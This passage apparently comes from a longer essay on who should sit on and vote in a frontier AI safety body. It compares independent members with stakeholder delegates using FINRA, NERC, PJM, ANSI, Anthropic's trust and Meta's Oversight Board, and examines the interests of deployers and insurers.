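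A statistician could explain the calculation to the delegate in a few minutes, though, and the hardest part of the decision would remain. Suppose the members agree on every fact, including that there is a 5% chance that the fix has failed and that a delay would reveal the failure. One member thinks a failed fix would do 10 times as much harm as the delay. The expected harm from release is then 5% of 10, or half the harm from the delay, so she votes for release. Another thinks a failed fix would do 50 times as much harm as the delay. That makes the expected harm from release two and a half times the harm from the delay, so he votes to wait. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point in 1953 that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

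Experts also have interests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year. A member who hopes to earn that at a developer in two years has a reason not to annoy developers now, while one who has built a career on warning about AI has a reason to find danger. These incentives can affect how even honest members interpret an ambiguous test.

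Thomas also doubts that a body needs its experts most on the board. In his design, technical staff would draft the rules, separate enforcement staff would run tests and audits, and the board would approve rules and settle disputes. He thinks board members should understand AI but above all need judgement, political skill and experience of challenging managers. An activist investor would therefore suit the role better than an eminent academic, in his view. If he is right, good staff can supply most of the expertise, so the need for it is hardly a reason to keep an insurer or a nurses' union off the board.

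The worry about bargaining is more serious. A delegate for deployers might support an early release in exchange for cheaper access to the model, while the bank customers whom the model might harm would bear the risk. Those customers can't organise and choose a delegate because they don't know in advance which of them will be harmed. An independent member may be the only member with no reason to bargain away their safety. Multi-stakeholder bodies have also had problems with capture.

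But a group can choose a member without giving that member orders. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the Bristol voters who had just elected him that he owed them his judgement as well as his effort, and that Parliament was not a meeting of ambassadors from hostile interests. A safety body could follow Burke by giving its delegates long fixed terms and not letting their groups recall them. A delegate chosen by hospitals would still know their concerns, but couldn't lose her seat over one vote. Some bargaining is also useful, because it lets a group with little at stake in a decision give way to one with a great deal at stake. Weighted voting is meant to achieve the same thing by formula.

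Speed matters most when a model is already doing damage. Independent members can meet the same evening, but a delegate may want to consult the thousands of people they represent first. A body can still respond quickly if it lets its chief executive act at once and has the board confirm or reverse the order within days. Rules about which tests to run change more slowly, so a month of consultation does little harm.

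Independent members don't guarantee fast rule-making either. Thomas expects a self-regulatory organisation to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, whoever sits on its board. He would let the organisation's public supervisor demand a new rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the organisation's response was inadequate.

### Harms that experts miss

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists expected the contamination of sheep there to pass within weeks, partly because they assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils. But much of the high ground is acid peat, where plants keep absorbing caesium, and the last restrictions on selling the sheep did not end until 2012.

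The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had foreseen some of the scientists' mistakes. To test one remedy, the scientists fenced sheep into plots on the hillside. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

AI testers could easily make similar mistakes. A nurse may know that her colleagues on night shifts let an AI agent use a doctor's login, a detail nobody designing a laboratory test would think to include. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a body measures only what companies and security agencies fear, it will overlook whole categories of harm, including those involving jobs, privacy and inequality, and the public won't trust it.

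One reply is that people can pass on what they know without voting, so the Cumbrian farmers needed the scientists to listen, not a seat on a committee. But the farmers did tell the scientists what they knew, and the scientists had no obligation to change anything. A vote would have made the farmers harder to ignore. A right to insist on a particular test might have done so too, and would have used their knowledge more directly.

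### FINRA's 12 and 10

Hassabis based his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces legally binding rules for those firms, and the firms fund FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. New rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

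FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor may have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must work in the industry or have done so recently. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors: three for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. The board appoints the others, including all the public governors. Most industry governors are therefore delegates, but investors, whom the rules are supposed to protect, do not elect any governors.

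Public governors outnumber industry governors by only 12 to 10. If everyone attends and the industry governors vote together, they need one public governor to join them for a tie and two for a win. On an AI body that could delay a release only by majority vote, a tie would be enough to let the release proceed. Thomas would have independent members outnumber the industry's by two or three. With 13 against 10, the industry would need two defections to block a delay.

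Nguyen and colleagues describe a problem they call "composition drift", which makes such defections more likely. Public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and can pull the whole board away from the public's priorities. For example, a retired official might pass the independence test when she is appointed and later take a consulting contract from a firm that hopes to please the industry. Nguyen and colleagues do not measure how often this has happened at FINRA, so drift is better treated as a known risk than as a proven failure.

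For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues don't rely on the board alone. They compare industry funding with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. Under their plan, only money from outside the industry would fund decisions about what counts as "safe". Developers would fund shared testing tools, and outside institutions would run the tests. Their distrust of industry money leads them to add delegates rather than remove them, with seats reserved for allied governments and public interest organisations.

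Thomas wants to fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would make the body less dependent on any single developer, but businesses and people who use AI would ultimately pay for a board on which only developers could elect members. If payment justifies a vote, as the landowners in the water districts claimed, those users have a good case for seats too. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote. Thomas thinks that foreign firms should not help write rules that American courts will enforce, and that their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

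### Choosing the people with no side

Whoever appoints the independent members gains some of the power that delegates would have had. Under Thomas's plan, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates. Each candidate would then need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice but wouldn't have to confirm it. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants this protection because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

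The procedure should produce members whom developers respect. But with 10 industry governors, any five could block a candidate. Those five couldn't appoint an ally, but they could keep rejecting critics until the committee proposed someone less critical. Patients, insurers and host communities would have no such power, though a body that wanted both independence and balance could give them the same right.

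The first independent members can't be appointed through this procedure, because there would be no sitting members to approve them. Thomas would have the statute name them or create a selection committee from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. On such a committee, interest groups would still vote once, to choose the first members. Choosing citizens at random would avoid some of the contest over appointments, but they would need more help from the staff.

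### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis hoped a new body could start work before the end of 2026. A few days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By autumn, the developers were reportedly planning to go ahead without the government.

Little of that plan is official. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with other leading developers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The details come from unnamed people who told The Information that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Stan (2026) gives the body's tentative name in *Google,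 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and notes that her outlet had not verified the report.

The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The working group was still debating whether the authority should also test models itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to agree within the industry before it became involved. 李's Chinese account of the same report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that a draft executive order had stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it.

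As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have published any rules for the authority's board or confirmed a launch. The reports name possible leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as chair, but not who would elect or dismiss them. They also show how few candidates have both expertise and distance from the industry. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already advises the US government's AI testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

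Membership is unsettled too. According to the Chinese account, the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though the standards might reach them later. Some people in the industry fear the authority would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow down. A rule that slows every developer can help the leader stay ahead, even if the leader proposes it for good reasons.

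FINRA's 12 public governors work under an agency that can rewrite their rules. Without such an agency, the authority's board would make the final decisions, so who sits on it would matter more than who sits on FINRA's board. Amodei has since asked for more than self-regulation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation on risk assessment, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies.

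The US government has asked companies to find independent people for their own boards. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The committee's members would still be directors of the company they were reviewing.

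### A trust that picks directors and a board that judges posts

Anthropic and Meta have each given independent people some power over the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors, while Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, rules on individual posts on Facebook and Instagram.

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | Elects and removes a majority of the company's directors | Decides whether a post stays up |
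| Who chooses new members | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Existing members, with formal appointment by a separate trust |
| Money | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Meta pays, through the separate trust |
| Appeals from outsiders | The trust hears none | Users can appeal, and the Board selects cases |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, sets out the trust's powers. If Anthropic were the developer in the 60-day case, the trustees could not order a delay, but they could elect directors who favoured one or replace directors who refused. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

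Anthropic's seven founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The other shareholders together will hold 49.9%, so they will be unable to change the result of those elections, just as Luxembourg was unable to change the result of votes on the Commission's proposals.

The trustees' power may be less secure than it looks. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the original arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would grow over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. If this is right, the trustees can restrain the company only when either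 the founders or the employees decline to overrule them.

Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people have no vote, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty. The trustees have no financial stake, which removes one temptation, but they still aren't answerable to anyone a model might harm.

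Facebook's Oversight Board has shown that an independent panel can rule against the company that funds it. In 2021, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. The board's inquiry depended on Facebook's cooperation, and the company declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions.

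Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the Board's advice on policy. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily but could not reverse the changes. An AI safety body with the same powers could block the release of one model but would have no control over the tests that later models had to pass.

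### A right to contest instead of a vote

Facebook's users can't vote on Meta's rules, but they can ask an outside panel to reconsider a decision. A safety body of independent members could go further and give outsiders an enforceable right to contest its decisions, without giving them a vote.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the theory behind this idea. He compares voters to authors and people who contest decisions to editors, who can send back a text they didn't write. Pettit wants contestation to supplement elections. Its great advantage is that an objection can succeed however few votes the objector holds. In the earlier example of weighted votes, host communities had only 8.3% of the voting power, but a sound objection from one village could succeed on appeal.

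If the independent members voted to release the model immediately, a consumers' association might object that nobody had tested it against the software that small banks use. An appeal panel could send the decision back until the testers had run that test. The association would need to know which tests the testers had already run, and the model would have to stay unreleased until the panel ruled. Otherwise, break-ins might happen before the association won its appeal. California's proposed shutdown power includes the same kind of precaution for appeals by developers. A two-week limit on appeals would fit within the 30 days that Hassabis proposes for testing.

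Thomas's plan gives this kind of right mainly to developers. A developer that disputes a finding could eventually appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Thomas would also require public comment when the supervisor asked for a new rule, but he describes no way for outsiders, such as bank customers, to appeal a model's approval.

If outsiders could appeal, some would abuse the right. A developer might object to every release by a competitor to slow it down. The panel could require objectors to name a specific danger that the testers had overlooked and to represent people who would face it. Groups without money would need help to meet that standard.

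Appeals work well against mistakes and omissions. But suppose the members did consider the small banks' software, agreed there was a 5% chance the fix had failed, and accepted that risk, while the association thinks 5% is far too high. If the panel can overrule the members on that, it has become a second safety body, and someone must decide who sits on it. If it can't, it will dismiss the appeal. So the people at risk would need a say earlier, when the body decides how large a chance of failure it will accept. Independent members could then apply that limit to each model without asking every group to vote on every release.

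## Deployers and other business users

Businesses that use AI may wait months for a better model if the limit on the acceptable chance of failure is strict, and may have to pay for a model's mistakes if the limit is loose.

The EU's AI Act has two main terms for these businesses. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as any person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority" for more than personal, non-professional activity. A downstream provider builds an AI model into a system that it offers to others. The model may be the firm's own, according to a table of definitions from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. OpenAI is therefore a downstream provider when it offers ChatGPT, so if a safety body used this term to define who qualifies for its users' seats, developers could end up holding them.

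### A hospital's triage tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads nurses' notes in the emergency department and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A software company sells the tool, which runs on a frontier model from a developer the hospital has never dealt with. The hospital is the deployer and the software company is the downstream provider. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so both have extra duties, although a July 2026 amendment postponed these until December 2027 at the earliest.

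Each party knows less about the model than the one before it in the chain. *Article 53* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the developer to give the authorities its test results if they ask. The software company is entitled to less. The minimum list in *Annex XII* includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the kind of data used to develop it, but no test results. In the 60-day case, the company could learn how many parameters the model has without learning how often it broke into a computer. The company could argue that break-ins are a limitation of the model and that Article 53 entitles it to understand such limitations, but the developer could answer that the details are a trade secret. Article 53 doesn't entitle the hospital to any documents, so the hospital depends on what the software company passes on.

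Contracts are meant to fill these gaps. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, access and help the suppliers will provide. But the software company may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that many firms rent models through a cloud company, or build on a product that contains someone else's model, as Microsoft's Copilot contains OpenAI's GPT. The firm in the middle may not have full information either. An AI agent can even call an outside web service whose owner does not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

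The hospital could try to save money by using a general-purpose chatbot for triage instead. The hospital would then count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. Normally the chatbot's supplier would have to tell the hospital about known failures and let it run tests. The supplier has neither duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, and a line in its terms of service might be enough.

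In July 2026 the Commission opened a channel for complaints that a developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models. Only downstream providers can use it, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the hospital suspects a fault in the model, it must rely on the software company to complain about its own supplier.

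The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals, to have competent staff oversee a high-risk system, to stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. But Alaap Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, says in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* that developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure.

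### Who pays

Suppose the tool rates a heart attack as minor, and the patient suffers permanent damage while she waits. In the United States she would probably sue the hospital, which owed her competent care whether or not it used AI. The hospital would then try to recover any payout from the software company, and its chances would depend on their contract.

A hospital sued over an AI error may recover little from the vendor. Most AI vendors refuse to guarantee that their outputs are accurate, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* adds that vendors usually try to exclude liability for outputs, particularly if the customer has modified the model, and that contracts often cap what vendors owe. If a court awarded a patient $3 million and the contract capped the vendor's share at $500,000, the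 hospital and its insurers would pay the other $2.5 million, and the model's developer might pay nothing.

Both law firms sell advice on such contracts and so have a reason to dwell on the dangers. But the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) also lists one-sided contract terms among the ways vendors shift risk to health care organisations, which often cannot tell what AI components their vendors have bought from others. The council's cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, including medical technology firms as well as hospitals.

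The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves some of the cost back to upstream suppliers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the maker of a defective component, which could include the model. A contract cannot remove this right. The directive doesn't compensate the hospital for its own losses, though, such as the cost of running the department by hand for a month.

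### What deployers could do with a vote

A hospital that uses an AI model may have to pay for a fault it could not see, in a model whose release it had no part in approving. This is the most natural complaint on behalf of deployers, and it supports giving them votes on what developers must disclose more than votes on each release. Better information would answer much of the complaint. If developers had to share test results and failure logs, a hospital could refuse a model it thought too risky, and it would be fairer to hold the hospital responsible for using one. Developers would prefer a narrow disclosure rule, which is a reason to give deployers a vote on it.

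Deployers also see how systems fail in use. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that a tool may behave differently in a hospital than it did in the vendor's demonstration, because the hospital's data and routines differ. Poorly trained staff may trust the tool too much or find ways around its safety controls. Developers may not hear about these problems unless a deployer reports them. This knowledge is most useful for designing tests and deciding which incidents to report, and less useful for deciding how much risk bank customers should bear.

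The third argument is that leaving a vendor is difficult. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that dissatisfied customers can either go elsewhere or complain, and that those who can't easily go elsewhere have a greater need for a say. A hospital that changes its triage tool has to move data, retrain staff and test the new system on its own patients. The council's guide recommends contracts that require at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor withdraws a product. Changing vendors may not help anyway, because the rival tool may run on the same model.

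A safety body could make that notice period useless by ordering the model off the market overnight. Hospitals may have their strongest claim to a vote on such withdrawals, because a sudden shutdown, like a faulty model, could harm their patients, and the developer's engineers may not know how long a busy emergency department can manage without the tool. Hospitals could vote on the rules for withdrawals in advance, such as whether an older model must remain available as a fallback, so that an urgent shutdown would not have to wait for them.

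### Customers with a stake in the supplier

Deployers also make money from early releases. The software company in the triage case can sell a better tool two months sooner, and its contracts limit what it pays if the tool fails. The hospital has more reason to be careful, because its own patients can sue it. But it pays nothing if the same model breaks into a bank. Fear of liability makes deployers protect people who can bring claims against them, a group that excludes most outside victims of AI incidents.

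Some of the largest deployers are hardly separate from developers. Microsoft sells Copilot and rents out OpenAI's models through its cloud, and it held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. If Microsoft voted as a deployer, a developer's shareholder would be voting on behalf of users. Hospitals can have mixed interests too. Mondaq's *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation. Should they own a piece of it?* discusses hospitals that supply data to AI developers and may keep rights in the resulting datasets. A hospital that earned money from a model would have a financial interest in the vote on its release.

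A deployer can also protect itself by contract. One sample clause that ArentFox Schiff reproduces requires the vendor to get the customer's written approval before changing the language model behind its product, and makes the vendor liable if outputs miss an agreed standard of accuracy. A hospital with that clause can veto a change of model. The bank customers in the 60-day case have no contract with the developer and nothing to bargain with, so if votes are scarce, they need a vote more than the hospital does.

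This objection is much weaker for a family doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reports that many medical practices sign AI contracts without clear answers about who owns the patients' data, what happens after a clinical error or how to end the agreement. Large deployers have the bargaining power, and they are also the most likely to own part of a developer. A governance body should therefore count a firm's vote with the developers' votes if the firm owns a significant share of a developer or earns much of its income from reselling models.

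### Whether small deployers need their own seat

The typical deployer is a small business. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, notes that most EU companies are small or medium-sized and that slightly larger ones have similar trouble with paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says deployers often assume that meeting the Act's requirements is the vendor's job.

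Small and large deployers sometimes want opposite things. A hospital chain with its own compliance department might accept expensive audits that a rural clinic could not afford, and might even welcome the advantage over smaller competitors. If one delegate represents both, the chain will probably choose the delegate, because it has staff to spare for the work.

A second seat would solve this but also give business another vote. Splitting the deployers' existing votes between large and small firms would be fairer. The small-business seat also needs a careful definition, because a 90-person developer could have taken the one on California's proposed commission.

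Even a well-defined seat does little good if nobody has time to fill it. Small electricity users, for example, already have votes on the safety of the American grid, but those votes count only if the users cast them.

### Ten segments and a two-thirds vote

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules that keep the continent's power grids running. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them before they become binding. According to NERC's *Nominations and Elections*, the people who vote on them belong to ten industry segments, each of which also has two representatives on the committee that manages the drafting.

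To pass, a proposed NERC standard needs responses from at least 75% of the voters who signed up for the ballot, including abstentions, and two-thirds approval in a weighted vote. NERC calculates the share of yes votes in each segment, ignoring abstentions, and averages the shares. A segment with fewer than ten voters gets a tenth of a full segment's weight for each voter.

This is how the count works in one of the invented cases in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), with the names of the segments added:

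| Segment | Yes | No | Share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Utilities that supply customers | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
| Utilities that depend on others' transmission lines | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
| Large electricity users | 0 | 0 | not counted |
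| Small electricity users | 0 | 0 | not counted |
| Government bodies | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability organisations | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |

The shares add up to 5.491, and dividing by the eight segments that voted gives 68.6%, so the standard passes. The weighting stops the transmission owners from winning by numbers alone. They cast 240 votes and the government bodies cast 10, so each government vote counts 24 times as much as a transmission owner's.

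In the example, the two segments for electricity users drop out of the count because the only large user abstains and none of the ten small users returns a ballot. Three small users could have defeated the standard by voting no. Their votes would have added three-tenths of a segment to the count, reducing approval to 66.2% (5.491 divided by 8.3), slightly below the required two-thirds. A chamber for small deployers could be equally powerful in a close vote, but the clinics would need to know about the vote and be able to judge the proposal. Paying for a few expert staff to advise them would probably help them more than a larger share of the votes.

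Real NERC ballots can be just as close. In January 2024 voters rejected a definition of the equipment that connects solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid, with 43.82% in favour. The drafters revised it, and in April it passed with 67.55%, according to Texas RE, the grid reliability organisation for Texas. A related definition failed again with 61.07%. High thresholds can make drafters answer objections, so they do not always produce deadlock. A revised standard for the same kind of equipment passed in July 2026 with 88.12%, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), although the council had voted against it.

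Repeated rejection is more serious when the rule is meant to prevent a disaster. After a freeze in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, FERC wanted stronger cold-weather rules for power stations. Voters twice rejected one of the resulting standards, according to RTO Insider's *Standards Committee Authorizes Shortened Ballots*. Section 321 of NERC's rules allows its board to act when voters fail to approve a standard that FERC has ordered. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reports that the board used this power to submit a cold-weather standard without ballot approval.

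An AI safety body would also need a way for its board to override the voters, but NERC's override works because FERC can order a standard and must approve the result. In a private body with no public supervisor, the same power would let the board ignore the voters.

The process may soon change. NERC's *MSPPTF White Paper* (2025) explains that the board wants standards to keep pace with new risks. NERC scheduled a ballot on new procedures for 16 to 26 October 2026, according to a Texas RE timetable. Changes to its rules also need FERC's approval.

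### Five sectors at PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its members vote in five sectors: transmission owners, generation owners, other suppliers, electric distributors and end-use customers. End-use customers include factories and the state offices that represent households. PJM converts each sector's vote into a fraction between 0 and 1, and a proposal needs about two-thirds of the total to pass, or roughly 3.33 out of 5 when every sector takes part.

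No sector can block a proposal alone, because the other four can still supply 4 points. Any two united sectors can block one, because the other three can supply at most 3. These rules favour whoever is content with the status quo. Customers and distributors, for example, could together stop a change they disliked, but they could not pass one without help from the companies that sell or carry power.

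In November 2025 PJM's members voted on a dozen plans for connecting data centres and other large users to a grid that was already short of generating capacity. None received two-thirds, according to Utility Dive. The vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 the board announced its own plan. The board had also made the final choice in 2021, when it picked from nine proposals to reform a pricing rule, but that time the members had a clear favourite, and the board chose the proposal with the highest sector-weighted vote (PJM, 2021).

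Deadlock therefore passes power to the board, which the members elect from candidates proposed by a nominating committee. According to PJM (2026), that committee has three board members, one of whom chairs it without a vote, and one representative from each of the five sectors. End-use customers thus have one of the seven votes on nominations.

Giving sectors equal votes has not ended complaints about incumbents. The legal scholar Shelley Welton argued in 2021 that regional grid operators are run too much like private clubs, and that established power companies use their position within them to slow the move to cleaner energy. In a filing, the Citizens Utility Board (2024) and other consumer advocates opposed a plan to let PJM propose changes to its planning rules regardless of how its members voted. They accused the transmission owners behind the plan of "economic protectionism" in favour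 of their own local projects. The filing comes from one side of the dispute, so it is weak evidence of the owners' motives, but it does show that the advocates valued the members' vote enough to defend it, even though customers are only one of five sectors.

If an AI governance body could stop a release only by voting to delay it, developers and their closest customers could get the release through just by preventing agreement.

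### A third of the seats

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write many US technical standards. It limits seats instead of weighting votes. Under its traditional test of balance, no interest category may fill more than a third of the voting seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. For other standards, no category may have a majority. ANSI also forbids any one interest from dominating the process, but it requires a check for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing.

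The categories vary with the subject. In ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026), a notice about a proposed energy rating for walls lists places for producers, specifiers, users and general interest, while one about medical device repair lists industry, regulators, users and general interest. The repair standard would apply to both manufacturers and hospitals that repair their own equipment, so a hospital could plausibly sit as a user or as industry. A hospital that adapts an AI model for its own wards would be just as hard to categorize.

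On a 15-member AI safety committee, the one-third limit would give developers at most five seats. They could not block a motion that needed two-thirds if the other ten members agreed. But if five firms that owned shares in developers held seats as users, the two groups would have the ten votes needed to pass any motion, and the committee would still satisfy the limit.

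## Insurers

Insurers seem well placed to check an alliance of developers and their business partners, because they don't sell AI models and have to pay when a model they cover does damage.

### How AI losses reach an insurer

Some insurers write policies specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling, through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, cover that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the cover began. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at first but 85% later, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. Such a policy gives the insurer little stake in a fault present from the start, however. In the 60-day case, the testers already know that the model sometimes breaks into computers, so a customer would struggle to claim that it had got worse.

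Insurers also bear other losses under older policies that don't mention AI. A policy that covers injuries caused by a firm's products may cover an injury caused by its AI product because nobody thought to exclude it. Fenwick, a law firm, compares this "silent AI" coverage with the early years of cyberattacks, when insurers found that their traditional policies might cover such attacks. They responded by adding exclusions and then offering separate cyber policies.

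Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. Suppose an insurer sells a hospital $10 million of cover and passes any losses above $2 million to a reinsurer. A $9 million claim costs the insurer $2 million and the reinsurer $7 million. The reinsurer may have similar contracts with dozens of insurers, so a fault in one AI model could expose it to losses on thousands of policies it didn't write.

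### Exclusions, and a thousand claims at once

Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts forms for much of the industry, wrote it. Insurers had asked for the wording, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) analysed the filing.

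The broadest of the three AI exclusions, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The second removes only the last of these, and the third is for policies that cover a firm's products. Insurers choose whether to add them. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. These requests don't show how many policies now contain them, and Insurance News expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication.

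AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the Financial Times. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI.

Insurers worry most that one fault could produce many claims at once. The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not a thousand or more claims from the same AI provider's mistake.

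Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million AI claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will get more than 20 in only one or two years out of a thousand, so it is fairly safe with $20 million in hand. Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and that they all have a claim if it fails and none otherwise. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which bankrupts it.

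For the same reason, developers have trouble finding enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only a small part of a multibillion-dollar claim.

### What insurers' money makes them care about

The case for giving insurers a vote is that accidents cost them money, so they want fewer of them. They also collect records of what went wrong at many firms and can compare developers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurance as historically "one of the most effective safety regulators the United States has".

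But an insurer loses money only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a developer's policy pays at most $10 million per accident, and the safety body can afford only one of two new tests. Test A would prevent ten accidents a year that do $1 million of damage each. Test B would remove a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage.

| | Average yearly damage prevented | Part the insurer would have paid |
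|---|---|---|
| Test A | $10 million | $10 million |
| Test B | $50 million | $0.1 million |

Test B does five times as much good, but test A is worth 100 times as much to the insurer. An insurer voting in its own interest would choose the wrong test. The public bears nearly all the damage above the limit, unless the developer can pay it.

The result changes if the $5 billion loss is spread over 1,000 businesses that lose $5 million each. If each business has its own policy with a $10 million limit, insurers pay for everything and would favour test B as strongly as the public does. So insurers could represent the victims of a widespread, medium-sized commercial failure rather well. But this is the kind of failure that worries them most, and they have no stake in it once they exclude it from their policies. They also have no stake in harm to people who have no policy and nobody to sue.

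Insurers can also stop covering a risk they voted to accept. Most business policies last a year, so an insurer could vote in March to release a model and exclude it from every policy it renews in January. Patients at a hospital that uses the model would still face the risk. The insurer's judgement in March would still have some value, but a party that can withdraw in nine months has less reason to think about the next ten years.

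An insurer doesn't necessarily want the risk to be low. It makes a profit when premiums exceed claims, and businesses that face no danger buy little insurance. If the danger doubled and the insurer could double its premiums, it might earn more. But it can't afford to misjudge the danger. Insurers are therefore good allies for anyone who wants honest testing and prompt incident reports, but less reliable ones on how much risk the public should accept.

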